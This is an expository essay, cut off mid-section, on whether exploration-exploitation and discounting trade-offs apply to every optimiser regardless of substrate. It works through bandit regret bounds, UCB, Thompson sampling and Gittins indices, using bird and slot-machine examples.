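# Do all optimisers face exploration-exploitation and discounting trade-offs, whatever they are made of?

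## What the claim says and the concepts it uses

At every step, an agent that learns by acting has to divide its effort between using what it already knows and finding out more, which researchers call the exploration-exploitation trade-off. It also has to decide how much a reward now should count against a reward later. Economists and computer scientists usually handle this by discounting, or giving a reward less weight the longer it takes to arrive. Both trade-offs appear in studies of animals, firms and software. Some researchers think that anything that makes choices has to face them, including a bacterium, an ant colony and a computer program.

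A bird feeds in a berry patch that yields 6 units of food a visit. Across the valley is a patch it has never tried, which is equally likely to yield 9 units a visit or 1. The untried patch yields 5 on average, so a bird with one visit left should stay with the patch it knows. With two visits left, it should try the new patch first, because it can then return there if the patch yields 9 and go back to the old one if it yields 1. The first visit brings 5 units on average and the second 7.5, for a total of 12.5, compared with 12 from visiting the old patch twice.

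Now take a program that chooses which of two headlines a news site shows. The current headline draws 6 clicks from each batch of readers, and an untried one will draw either 9 or 1 per batch, with equal chance. The program should keep the current headline if one batch remains and test the new one if two remain. The calculation is the same as before because it doesn't depend on whether a bird or a computer is choosing.

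But the sum leaves some things out. Crossing the valley uses energy and exposes the bird to hawks, while the program risks a few clicks. If the site has a good model of its readers, the program can test the headline on simulated readers without losing any clicks. The bird's brain probably doesn't do the arithmetic above when the bird decides to cross.

### Optimisers and what they are made of

An optimiser is a system whose choices tend to score well against some objective over a range of circumstances. A thermostat qualifies because it brings a room to 20 degrees in January and in May, whereas a stone rolling down into a valley does not, because any ledge stops it. The definition doesn't require thoughts or feelings. The biologist Michael Levin uses the word "goal" similarly in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), where a goal-directed system is a feedback system that operates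 to maximise some state of affairs.

The substrate is the physical material and mechanism that implements an optimiser, such as neurons, a single cell, silicon or light. A statement is substrate-independent if it is true of every optimiser facing a given kind of problem, whatever implements it. A thermostat is not a counterexample to the claim about exploration, because it has a fixed response to every temperature and nothing to find out, so it faces no exploration problem. The claim worth examining concerns optimisers that must learn something by acting and whose choices have consequences over more than one step.

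Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that different physical materials can carry out the same function. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes it as relevantly different physical systems realising, or being able to realise, the same cognitive kind. Human memory depends on the hippocampus and bee memory on the mushroom bodies, which are very different structures, and a silicon chip might one day support memory too. Software is the usual analogy, since the command "copy" doesn't rely on the same physical process on every machine that runs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives mousetraps and valve lifters as ordinary examples outside the study of minds.

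Polger notes that most theorists treat this as an empirical claim, and some famous cases have looked weaker on inspection. Experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could apparently still see, which suggested that auditory tissue could do the work of visual tissue. Sceptics replied that the function was not quite the same, because the ferrets saw far worse than normal ones, and that the tissue was not entirely different, because their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. The same two doubts can be raised about any comparison between a bird and a program.

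The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes multiple *realizability*, which concerns possible realisers, from multiple *realization*, which concerns actual ones. The two call for different kinds of evidence. A proof about a decision problem applies to every possible optimiser that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has built, but it does not show whether a given animal meets them. An experiment provides evidence about the organisms or devices tested.

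The other tool for keeping these matters apart is the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of description. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) distinguishes four nearly independent levels for describing a nervous system: the nature of the computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. The version that became standard, from Marr's book *Vision*, has three levels, which the Penguin Random House listing of the MIT Press edition gives as computational, algorithmic and hardware implementation. According to Marr, the problem determines the nature of the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both.

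### Three versions of the claim

"All optimisers face these trade-offs" can mean at least three things. It can mean that every optimiser facing the problem has to give up some reward to gain information, or some present reward to gain future reward. It can also mean that all optimisers give up the same amount, or that they all handle the trade-off in the same way.

By Marr's reasoning, the claim that the trade-offs exist is the most likely to be substrate-independent, because it concerns only the problem. The claim that optimisers share a common solution is the least likely, because it concerns algorithms, which depend partly on hardware. The claim about how large the trade-offs are falls between the two, because their size depends partly on the problem, such as how many visits it takes to tell a good patch from a bad one, and partly on the body, such as how much food or computing time a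 visit uses and how much risk it carries.

Each claim can fail while another stands. The existence claim fails for a bird that can see from its perch how many berries the other patch holds, because it learns this without giving up a visit. The equal-price claim fails when some computer programs are compared with animals. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from reward, have traditionally owned the simulator in which their programs learn. They can therefore generate millions of trial runs at negligible extra cost, which no animal has been able to do.

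Optimisers with the same substrate can still settle on different solutions to the same trade-off. In *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026), two foraging agents move between sites where travel carries a penalty, and they split the reward when they are at the same site. Both follow the ε-greedy rule, which usually takes the option that looks best but takes a random one with a small fixed probability ε. The stable outcomes, in which neither agent gains by changing its exploration rate alone, are of three types: both agents explore, both stay, or one explores and the other stays. In the third type, the agents behave in opposite ways despite sharing the same kind of rule and the same landscape, so different behaviour is poor evidence that two optimisers face different trade-offs.

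*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) is about how agents solve the exploration-exploitation trade-off, although its title reads like a denial that the trade-off exists. It finds that an agent trained on a purely greedy objective, with no added bonus for novelty, can still explore if it has memory and its environment is structured. Such an agent doesn't need a separate incentive to explore, but it still forgoes the known reward whenever it tries something untested.

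### The decision problem and the discount factor

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. For the bird, the state might be its position and the actions "stay" and "cross". A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or after each history of states, actions and rewards. The usual objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards, each with a weight that shrinks with delay:

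$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so small differences in γ lead to large relative differences in weight over long delays.

| γ | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 steps |
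| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1,000 steps |

A reward 100 steps away counts nearly fourteen thousand times as much at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9. The effective horizon, roughly 1/(1−γ), is the number of steps ahead that carry most of the weight. It is a fair guide to which events can influence a choice, although at γ = 0.9 the first ten steps carry only about 65 per cent of the total weight. An agent with γ = 0.9 prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 in ten steps, while an agent with γ = 0.99 prefers to wait.

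The discount factor also affects whether exploration is worthwhile, because the benefit of information always comes later. If the bird makes an endless series of visits, staying with the old patch has a return of 6/(1−γ). Crossing once, and then using whichever patch turned out better, has an expected return of 5 + 7.5γ/(1−γ), which is higher only if γ is above 0.4. An impatient bird, with γ below 0.4, maximises its own expected discounted return by never exploring.

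An agent can face the discounting trade-off without the exploration-exploitation one. If it already knows all the transition probabilities and rewards, it can compute the best policy in advance using a family of methods called dynamic programming. Rawat distinguishes these methods, which require the transition and reward functions, from reinforcement learning, which works from sampled experience. An agent with full knowledge has nothing to explore, but it may still have to choose between a small reward soon and a large one later.

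Instead of discounting by a fixed γ, an agent can maximise average reward, the long-run reward per step, which uses no discount factor. One attraction of a constant γ is time consistency. A plan preferred today is still preferred when its later steps fall due, because every step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction. A constant γ also resembles a constant hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the agent, or the reward it waits for, is lost. An animal with a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step has a 0.37 chance of surviving 100 steps, and γ = 0.99 gives a reward 100 steps away a weight of 0.37. A short horizon can also result from limited ability rather than preference or danger. A bounded agent, one whose computation, memory, data or energy limits how well it can choose, may be unable to look more than a few steps ahead. Some researchers argue that the substrate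 itself limits how intelligent a system can become.

### Bandits and regret

To study exploration alone, researchers reduce the MDP to a single state. The result is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know, and it sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Experimenters have given versions of the problem to people, computer programs and a slime mould, which has no neurons. In most versions the rewards are noisy, so a good arm sometimes gives a low reward. The bird could learn a patch's value from one visit, but here the agent has to try an arm several times to estimate its average reward.

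Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best arm. If the patch across the valley is worth 1, the bird that tries it once has a regret of 5, which grows no further. If the patch is worth 9, the bird that never tries it loses 3 units on every visit, so its regret is 300 after a hundred visits and keeps growing. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes exploration as a sacrifice of immediate reward that reduces regret in the long run. It adds the condition, often left unstated, that the agent needs grounds to believe that something better may be out there. A bird that knows the other patch cannot be worth more than 5 has no reason to cross, however many visits remain.

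### Who says the trade-offs are universal

Universal claims are common in this literature, mostly as opening remarks or proposals, and they need support from proofs about decision problems and experiments on actual systems. Mintz and Fu (2022) write in *Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* that the opposing approaches of exploration and exploitation are very general, "applying any time a decision must be made", by cells and animals as much as by groups. Even if the question of how much to explore always arises, the answer in their results depends on the environment. They model exploration as mutation and let the best trait oscillate over time. When it oscillates fast, the best exploration rate is close to zero, at least for populations that start with a low rate. As the oscillation slows, the best rate jumps to an intermediate value, then falls towards zero again as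 the environment becomes nearly still.

Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental (2026) make a bolder claim in *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence*, which compares ant colonies with random forests. When a colony of the ant *Temnothorax albipennis* needs a new nest, its scouts inspect sites and lead nestmates to acceptable ones, recruiting more persistently for better sites. The colony moves once recruitment to one site passes a threshold. A random forest is a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is built from a random sample of the data and may consider only a random subset of the input variables at each branching. Fokoué and colleagues argue that the two are the same abstract system, with the ants' random search corresponding to the trees' random choice of variables. They write that the trade-off between exploration and exploitation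 "transcends the specific substrate" and that the best balance satisfies the same mathematical condition in every such system. This comes close to claiming that all such systems face the trade-off, that it is equally severe in each, and that they share a common solution.

The mathematics underneath is a formula for the variance of an average. If $N$ estimates each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

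$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\sigma^2$$

If 100 estimates each have variance 1, their average has a variance of 0.406 when the correlation between them is 0.4, and 0.109 when it is 0.1. Averaging therefore helps a group more when its members' errors are independent. The formula is substrate-independent, since it holds for ants, trees and thermometers alike, but it is not about exploration, because thermometers don't explore.

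A random forest does not explore in the sense used in bandit problems. All its data are collected before the first tree is grown, and a tree that may not use the best variable loses accuracy without gaining any new observation. An ant that inspects a poor site spends time but learns something about the world. The simulations by Fokoué and colleagues support this distinction. The forest made its smallest errors at an intermediate level of randomness, whereas the simulated ants, choosing among 20 sites, made fewer errors the more they explored. The ants therefore faced no trade-off in accuracy, although colonies that explored more took longer to converge. The formal mapping between forests and ants also contains a slip. The theorem pairs the share of variables open to a tree with an ant's probability of exploring, but a larger share makes trees more alike, while more exploration makes the ants'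 assessments less alike. The simulations use one minus the share instead.

Levin proposes a scale for comparing agents of any make-up, a rubric "applicable regardless of the physical implementation". His measure is the cognitive light cone, the boundary in space and time of the events that a system can measure, model and try to affect. A tick's cone is tiny. A dog's includes much of the past but little of the future, and Levin thinks it impossible to get a dog to care about what will happen in two weeks. Humans plan decades ahead and sometimes act on a planetary scale. In his most interesting case, similar cells have very different horizons depending on what they are connected to. Cells in a healthy body maintain organs for as long as a century. When cells turn cancerous and lose their electrical connections to their neighbours, they multiply in a way that may kill the host, and themselves,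 within a year.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, compare a bacterium that tracks local sugar concentration with a human who works to stabilise food prices over the coming century. They now treat the cone as having many dimensions that need not grow together, since a honey bee can navigate over long distances but has little reach in time. Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, go further and propose a "substrate-independent invariant of cognition": cells and AI systems alike build internal maps of a problem and move through them by reducing error. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, place cells, brains and artificial agents in common spaces and find that known systems form a few clusters with large empty regions between them. The empty regions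 could mark systems that are impossible or that evolution has not produced.

Placing different agents on a common scale does not show that they face a common trade-off. The light cone also differs from a discount factor. It marks how far an agent's goals reach, which *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022) separates from the physical states the agent can get to, whereas the discount factor γ sets how much the agent cares about each step within that reach. A tick that does nothing about next week may give next week almost no weight or may be unable to represent it, and its cone looks the same in both cases. Levin himself writes that the rubric needs much more work before anyone can apply it directly to animals or AI.

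## Proofs that a learner must give up reward for information

A slot machine has two arms. Arm A pays one coin on 60 per cent of pulls and arm B on 50 per cent. A learner that doesn't know these rates has to pull B now and then to check that it isn't the better arm, and each of those pulls earns a tenth of a coin less, on average, than pulling A. Statisticians have proved roughly how many such pulls any good learner must make by comparing this machine with another one.

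### Two machines that differ in one arm

On the other machine, arm A still pays on 60 per cent of pulls, but arm B pays on 70 per cent. A learner that almost never pulls B gets almost the same coins from both machines, so it can't tell which one it is playing and will act almost the same way on both. That is fine on the first machine, but on the second the learner misses the better arm in nearly every round. To do well on both, it has to pull B often enough to tell the machines apart, and on the first machine each of those pulls earns less on average than pulling A would.

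Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, turn this into a proof of a few lines. It needs a measure of how much evidence one pull provides, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an arm that pays with probability $p$, compared with an arm that pays with probability $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p\,(\ln p-\ln q) + (1-p)\,\bigl[\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\bigr]$$

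The divergence is zero when the two arms are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For arms that give a reward 50 and 70 per cent of the time, it is 0.087.

Pulls of arm A provide no evidence about which machine the learner is playing, because A is the same on both. All the evidence comes from B, and after $T$ rounds it adds up, on average, to the expected number of pulls of B times 0.087. Any difference between the learner's behaviour on the two machines has to come from that evidence. If B takes up an average share $x$ of the rounds on the first machine and $y$ on the second, then

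$$\mathbb{E}[N_B(T)]\cdot \mathrm{KL}(0.5,\,0.7)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(x,y)$$

where $N_B(T)$ is the number of pulls of B on the first machine. A good learner has $x$ close to 0 and $y$ close to 1. The right-hand side is then close to $\ln\frac{1}{1-y}$, where $1-y$ is the share of rounds that the learner wastes on A when B is better. If it wastes only a handful of rounds out of $T$, that share is around $1/T$ and the right-hand side is around $\ln T$. So the learner must pull B about $\ln T/0.087$ times on the first machine, or 106 times in 10,000 rounds.

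A machine on which B pays only slightly more than 60 per cent is harder to rule out. The evidence per pull drops towards 0.0204, so the number of pulls needed rises to about 451. By then the evidence has added up to 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, which corresponds to odds of 10,000 to 1. The odds must be that long because a learner that wrongly gives up on B may lose reward in every remaining round. It must therefore limit that mistake to about once in $T$ attempts.

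*Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) uses the same argument for arms whose hidden states change over time, rather than arms with fixed rates. The proof takes two problems that are hard to tell apart but have different best arms, and shows that the learner's good behaviour on one limits what it can do on the other.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

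Each pull of an inferior arm adds that arm's gap, the difference between its average reward and the best arm's, to the learner's regret. A minimum number of pulls therefore implies a minimum regret. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved the classic result in 1985. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, a memorial paper for Lai, state it as

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{\ln T}\;\ge\;\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{KL}(\theta_i,\theta_{\mathrm{best}})}$$

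Here $R_T$ is the expected regret after $T$ rounds, $\Delta_i$ is the gap of arm $i$, and the sum runs over the inferior arms. The parameters $\theta_i$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{best}}$ determine the reward distributions of arm $i$ and the best arm. For a slot machine, they are the payment rates. In the long run, regret must grow at least as fast as $\ln T$ times the sum on the right.

The bound covers only "consistent" policies, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ (such as $T^{0.1}$) on every machine in the class under study. Without this restriction the bound would be false, because a policy that always pulls arm A never explores, yet has no regret on the first machine. The restriction excludes this policy because its regret grows in proportion to $T$ on any machine where B is better. Garivier and colleagues use nearly the same condition under another name and describe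 it as classical and well accepted, but quite strong.

For the machine that pays 60 and 50 per cent, the gap is 0.1 and the divergence is 0.0204, so regret grows at least like $4.9\ln T$. Over 10,000 rounds that is about 45 coins, less than 1 per cent of the best possible earnings of 6,000. A learner that never finds out that A is better, and so plays B every round, loses 1,000.

The figure of 45 is only an indication, because the theorem describes what happens as $T$ grows without limit. It is easy to see the formula give absurd answers at a fixed $T$:

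| Better arm pays (worse arm pays 0.5) | Lai–Robbins formula at 10,000 rounds | Regret from pulling the worse arm every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45 | 1,000 |
| 0.51 | 460 | 100 |
| 0.501 | 4,605 | 10 |

In the lower two rows, the theorem's minimum loss is larger than the most a learner could lose, because 10,000 rounds are too few for the theorem to apply to arms this similar.

Garivier and colleagues found the same problem in simulation. They ran Thompson sampling, a method described below, on six arms that gave a reward between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time. Its average regret over 500 runs stayed below the Lai–Robbins curve unless $T$ was extremely large. They divide learning into three phases. At first the learner pulls all arms about equally and regret grows almost linearly, then differences between the arms start to show, and finally regret grows logarithmically. In practice the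 learner may never reach the last phase, particularly with many arms.

They also prove a bound for the early rounds, which holds for any policy that pulls a best arm at least as often on average as random pulling would, on every machine in the class and over any number of rounds. If one arm gives a reward 50 per cent of the time and the other 51 per cent, such a policy must pull the worse arm at least a quarter of the time for the first 600 rounds or so. This early bound matters more than the logarithmic one for a short-lived learner.

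### The worst case

Another bound applies at every $T$ and to every policy, consistent or not. For rewards between 0 and 1, $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, Garivier and colleagues give it as

$$\sup_{\nu} R_{T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{20}\min\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\}$$

where the supremum runs over all possible machines $\nu$. However clever the policy, there is some machine on which its regret is at least this large. The Lai–Robbins bound is about every machine but only some policies, whereas this one is about every policy but only some machines. A policy that always pulls arm A has no special exemption here, since the worst machine for it is one where B is better.

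The square root comes from choosing the gap between arms that makes the learner lose the most reward. Telling apart two arms whose rates differ by $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls (Liu, Li and Lui, 2026, *Quantum Multi-Armed Bandits and Linear Bandits*). The learner finds the best arm quickly if the gap is large, and may never find it if the gap is tiny but then loses almost nothing, so the loss is greatest in between. With $K$ arms, each gets about $T/K$ pulls, so a gap of about $\sqrt{K/T}$ is just too small to detect. A learner that misses it for $T$ rounds loses about $T\sqrt{K/T} = \sqrt{KT}$ in reward.

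With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the gap between average payoffs that makes learning hard is around 0.014, and $\sqrt{KT}$ is 141. The proof guarantees regret of at least a twentieth of that, about 7 coins. The bound's growth rate is more informative than its constant. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the unavoidable regret.

### What the proofs assume

In these proofs, a policy can use random numbers and all the rewards received so far. The proofs hold whether neurons, chemical reactions or a processor carry out the policy, and however long the calculation takes. Even a Bayesian agent that weighs every computable world with unlimited computing power follows such a policy, so the inequality about evidence applies to it too. The results depend only on assumptions about the learner's situation.

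The rewards must be unknown in a way that leaves open some possible machine on which the neglected arm is the best. If the neglected arm couldn't beat the learner's preferred arm on any possible machine, the divergence in the formula counts as infinite and the bound is zero. The bird that knows the other patch can't be worth more than 5 is in this position. Garivier and colleagues report that a learner can keep its regret below a fixed limit for ever if it knows the best arm's average reward, even without knowing which arm that is.

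The proof also requires that the learner see only the reward of the arm it pulls, and that this reward carry no information about the other arms. It counts pulls of B because they are the only source of evidence about B. If the learner could watch B's coins while pulling A, it would gain evidence about B in every round without giving up reward. The form of the observation matters too. *Quantum Multi-Armed Bandits and Stochastic Linear Bandits Enjoy Logarithmic Regrets* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents quantum algorithms that beat the square-root rate by querying the arms in a way that ordinary samples don't allow.

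The trade-off requires limited trials, so that a round spent on B can't be spent on A. A learner with unscored practice pulls could gather its evidence first, as many computer programs do in a simulator. Noise affects how many trials the learner needs. If one pull revealed B's value, as one visit reveals the value of the bird's patch, the learner would give up reward only once and regret would stop growing.

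None of these conditions refers to what the learner is made of. The learner's body can still affect whether they hold, as with the bird that can see the far patch from its perch.

### Methods that match the bounds

A lower bound could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and the way to find out is to look for a policy that reaches it. Lai and Robbins found one in the same 1985 paper, using an idea now known as the upper confidence bound, or UCB. The learner adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far. The bonus is larger for arms it has tried less, and it pulls the arm with the highest total. In a popular version from 2002 by Peter Auer and colleagues, the total for arm $a$ in round $t$ is

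$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the learner has pulled it.

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the learner has pulled A 900 times, with an average of 0.6, and B 100 times, with an average of 0.5. A's total is 0.6 plus a bonus of 0.12, or 0.72, and B's is 0.5 plus a bonus of 0.37, or 0.87. The learner therefore pulls B, even though B has the lower average. If the averages don't change, it keeps pulling B until it has done so about 280 times in total, then goes back to A. Because $\ln t$ keeps growing, the bonus of an arm slowly rises while the arm isn't being pulled, so the learner never abandons any arm for good.

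Ren and Zhang quote the guarantee that Auer's group proved for this rule. For the machine with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, it limits regret to about 737 coins over 10,000 rounds, sixteen times the Lai–Robbins figure. Later versions, such as kl-UCB, which computes its bonus from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reach the Lai–Robbins constant. Ren and Zhang also prove a bound for arms with normally distributed rewards, when the learner knows the number of rounds and the noise level. With a gap of 0.1 between the mean rewards and a standard deviation of 0.5, regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 56, compared with 46 from the Lai–Robbins formula. Unlike the formula, their bound is guaranteed to hold at 10,000 rounds.

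William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for clinical trials. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's reward rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest value. Each distribution narrows as the learner tries that arm, so an arm it has hardly tried has a wide distribution that sometimes produces a high value.

In the position just described, a learner using Thompson sampling that started with no preference among payment rates would pull B about 3 per cent of the time, whereas the UCB rule would be certain to pull it. Thompson sampling also reaches the Lai–Robbins bound for a broad family of reward distributions that includes win-or-lose arms. The two methods can therefore lose nearly the same amount of reward in the long run while behaving differently from round to round, because UCB adds bonuses and Thompson sampling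 uses random draws.

For the worst case, a UCB rule called MOSS achieves regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, and since 2017 researchers have had rules that match both bounds at once. The two bounds therefore accurately describe how much reward a learner must give up in these problems, up to a constant factor in the worst case. A purely greedy learner, which adds no exploration bonus and does not randomise, reaches them in some special settings. But Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues note in *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) that in the ordinary two-armed problem it has a positive probability of never finding the best arm.

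### How discounting sets the value of exploration

Regret gives every round the same weight. With discounting, the best policy may be never to explore, as in the example of the impatient bird. The following example shows how much reward an agent should give up for information at different values of γ.

A safe arm pays $s$ in every round. An untried arm will pay 1 in every round for ever with probability $p$, and otherwise always 0. One pull settles which. If the agent stays with the safe arm, its discounted total is $s/(1-\gamma)$. If it tries the other arm once and returns to the safe one after a failure, its expected total is

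$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma}+(1-p)\frac{\gamma s}{1-\gamma}$$

Trying is better when this is larger than $s/(1-\gamma)$, which happens when

$$s<\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With $p$ = 0.2, the highest safe payment worth interrupting depends on γ as follows:

| γ | Try the new arm if the safe arm pays less than | Part due to the value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
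| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

An agent with discount factor γ = 0 considers only the next reward, so it never gives up reward for information. An agent with γ = 0.99 will give up a safe reward of 0.95 to try an arm that fails four times out of five. The two agents run on the same machine and have the same beliefs, and each acts optimally for its own discount factor.

With $s$ = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, trying the new arm loses 0.5 on average in the first round. The agent has a 20 per cent chance of gaining 0.3 in every round after that. The discounted value of that chance is 0.54, only just more than the loss, so a slightly less patient agent would not try the new arm.

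The threshold in the middle column is the Gittins index of the untried arm. In general, an arm's Gittins index is the fixed payment per round at which the agent is indifferent between taking that payment for ever and pulling the arm at least once, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. The formula is

$$G=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}$$

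where $\tau$ is the round in which the agent stops pulling the arm, and the supremum picks the best rule for when to stop. It is the best discounted reward per unit of discounted time that the agent can get from the arm. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, split the index into the expected immediate reward and a "learning component", which is the last column of the table.

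John Gittins and David Jones proved in the 1970s that an agent facing a bandit problem maximises its expected discounted reward by always pulling the arm with the highest index. This was surprising because each arm's index can be calculated without looking at the other arms. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) retells a story in which a well-known researcher, told that someone had solved the bandit problem, replied that it wasn't the kind of problem that could be solved.

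Scully and Terenin's own example has boxes instead of arms, and a fee for opening each box instead of discounting. An agent has an open box worth 10 and can keep only one prize. Two closed boxes cost 1 each to open. One holds 14 with probability one half, the other holds 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose the one that may hold 14, because it would gain 1 on average after the fee, compared with 0.6 from the other.

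But the agent can open both boxes, and its expected total is then 11.4 if it starts with the long shot and 11.3 if it starts with the other. A box's index is the value that another, already open box would need to have for paying the fee to just break even. The index is 13 for the long shot and 12 for the other box, so it gives the right order directly. Looking one step ahead undervalues the long shot because it ignores what the agent can still do after a failure. The example has no discount factor, so even a learner with no impatience may have to give up reward to explore.

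The theorem holds only if the arms are independent, each arm stays as it is while the agent pulls others, and the weights shrink by the same factor γ at every step. If the agent has a fixed number of rounds and no discounting, choosing by the Gittins index can be suboptimal. Lai and Fu Chang showed in 1987, as Ren and Zhang point out, that a UCB-type formula approximates the Gittins index. The bonus in UCB is closely related to the learning component of the index.

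### Settling on the worse arm for ever

A consistent policy keeps trying inferior arms for as long as it runs, but an optimal discounting agent may stop. In the last example, an agent with γ = 0.9 and a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.8 never tries the new arm, so it has a one-in-five chance of using the worse arm forever.

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that even an agent that experiments can give up the better option for good. It treated a seller's possible prices as the arms of a bandit, with an unknown chance of a sale at each price. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes the question as whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually. The answer is generally no. A seller can have bad luck with the better price, drop it, and never return, because there is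 too little to gain from trying it again.

A small calculation shows how likely such a mistake can be. A safe arm always pays half a coin. The other arm pays one coin either 60 per cent of the time (a good arm) or 40 per cent of the time (a bad one), and the two kinds are equally likely. Its expected payment is therefore also half a coin at the start, so the learner gives up no expected reward by trying it. Each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Once the odds fall below $1-\gamma$, another pull loses more expected reward than it gains, even if it would reveal which kind of arm it is. With γ = 0.9, this happens once failures outnumber successes by six. A good arm has an 8.8 per cent chance of eventually reaching that point.

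So an optimal agent with γ = 0.9 permanently abandons the better arm at least 8.8 per cent of the time. The true figure is higher, because one more pull gives the agent much less than full information, so it gives up sooner. The same reasoning with γ = 0.99 gives at least 0.8 per cent. A higher γ reduces the risk of permanently abandoning the better arm, but no γ below 1 eliminates it.

Sellers can also get stuck at a poor price without any bad luck there. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the chance of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4-0.9p$ or $0.8-0.3p$. At a price of 1, the chance is 0.5 on both lines, so the seller learns nothing about which is true from whether a customer buys. A seller who gives the second line a probability of two thirds, and who maximises the expected income from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. That belief never changes, so the seller charges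 1 every time. This loses 8 per cent of the available income if the first line is true, where the best price is 0.78, and 6 per cent if the second is true, where the best price is 1.33.

That seller is short-sighted, but Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller who looks ahead, discounts and follows the optimal policy can end in the same trap with positive probability. Harrison and colleagues remark that discounting is crucial to this result. They study a long but finite run of customers without discounting, where two small modifications of the short-sighted policy keep the total loss below a fixed limit.

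These results limit what the Lai–Robbins bound implies about optimisers in general. A learner must keep exploring forever if it is required to do well in the long run on every machine. An agent with γ below 1 has a different objective, which it can meet perfectly without satisfying that requirement. If the agent in the calculation above settles on the worse arm, its regret grows in proportion to $T$, but its behaviour is still optimal for its own objective. It also gives up some reward when it explores, but how much it should give up depends on its γ.

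### From a theorem to an actual system

No learner can have low regret on every machine of the kind described while hardly ever pulling the inferior arms. The proof covers only this class of problems, so we still have to check whether a given animal or program meets its conditions.

Suppose a bird inherits a taste for red berries and never tries blue ones. It isn't a consistent learner, because it would die in a wood where the red berries were poisonous, so the Lai–Robbins bound doesn't apply to it. If its ancestors always lived where red berries were best, natural selection would not have prepared it for every possible wood, and it loses nothing by not exploring.

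Berry patches also differ from slot machines in that their value depends on past visits, because birds empty them and they grow back. Ren and Zhang list extensions of the bound to some problems with changing states, but each extension has its own conditions, and someone has to check whether the patch meets them.

To apply the bounds to an animal, a biologist would need to know what it can see without trying, what it inherits and how many trials it gets, and to estimate how steeply it discounts future rewards. Without that estimate, the biologist couldn't tell whether an animal that gives up on the better patch is a poor learner or an optimal one with a low discount factor γ.

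## Proofs that make exploration free or cheaper

The lower bounds apply to a learner that works alone, has no practice pulls, and sees only the reward of the arm it pulls, which tells it nothing about the other arms. When one of these conditions fails, the learner may give up less reward to get information, and sometimes it gives up none.

### Seeing every reward

Suppose the slot machine with rates of 60 and 50 per cent shows the result of both arms in every round, but pays out only for the arm the learner pulled. Researchers call this full feedback. The learner should pull the arm with the higher average so far, because it will see the other arm's result without pulling it.

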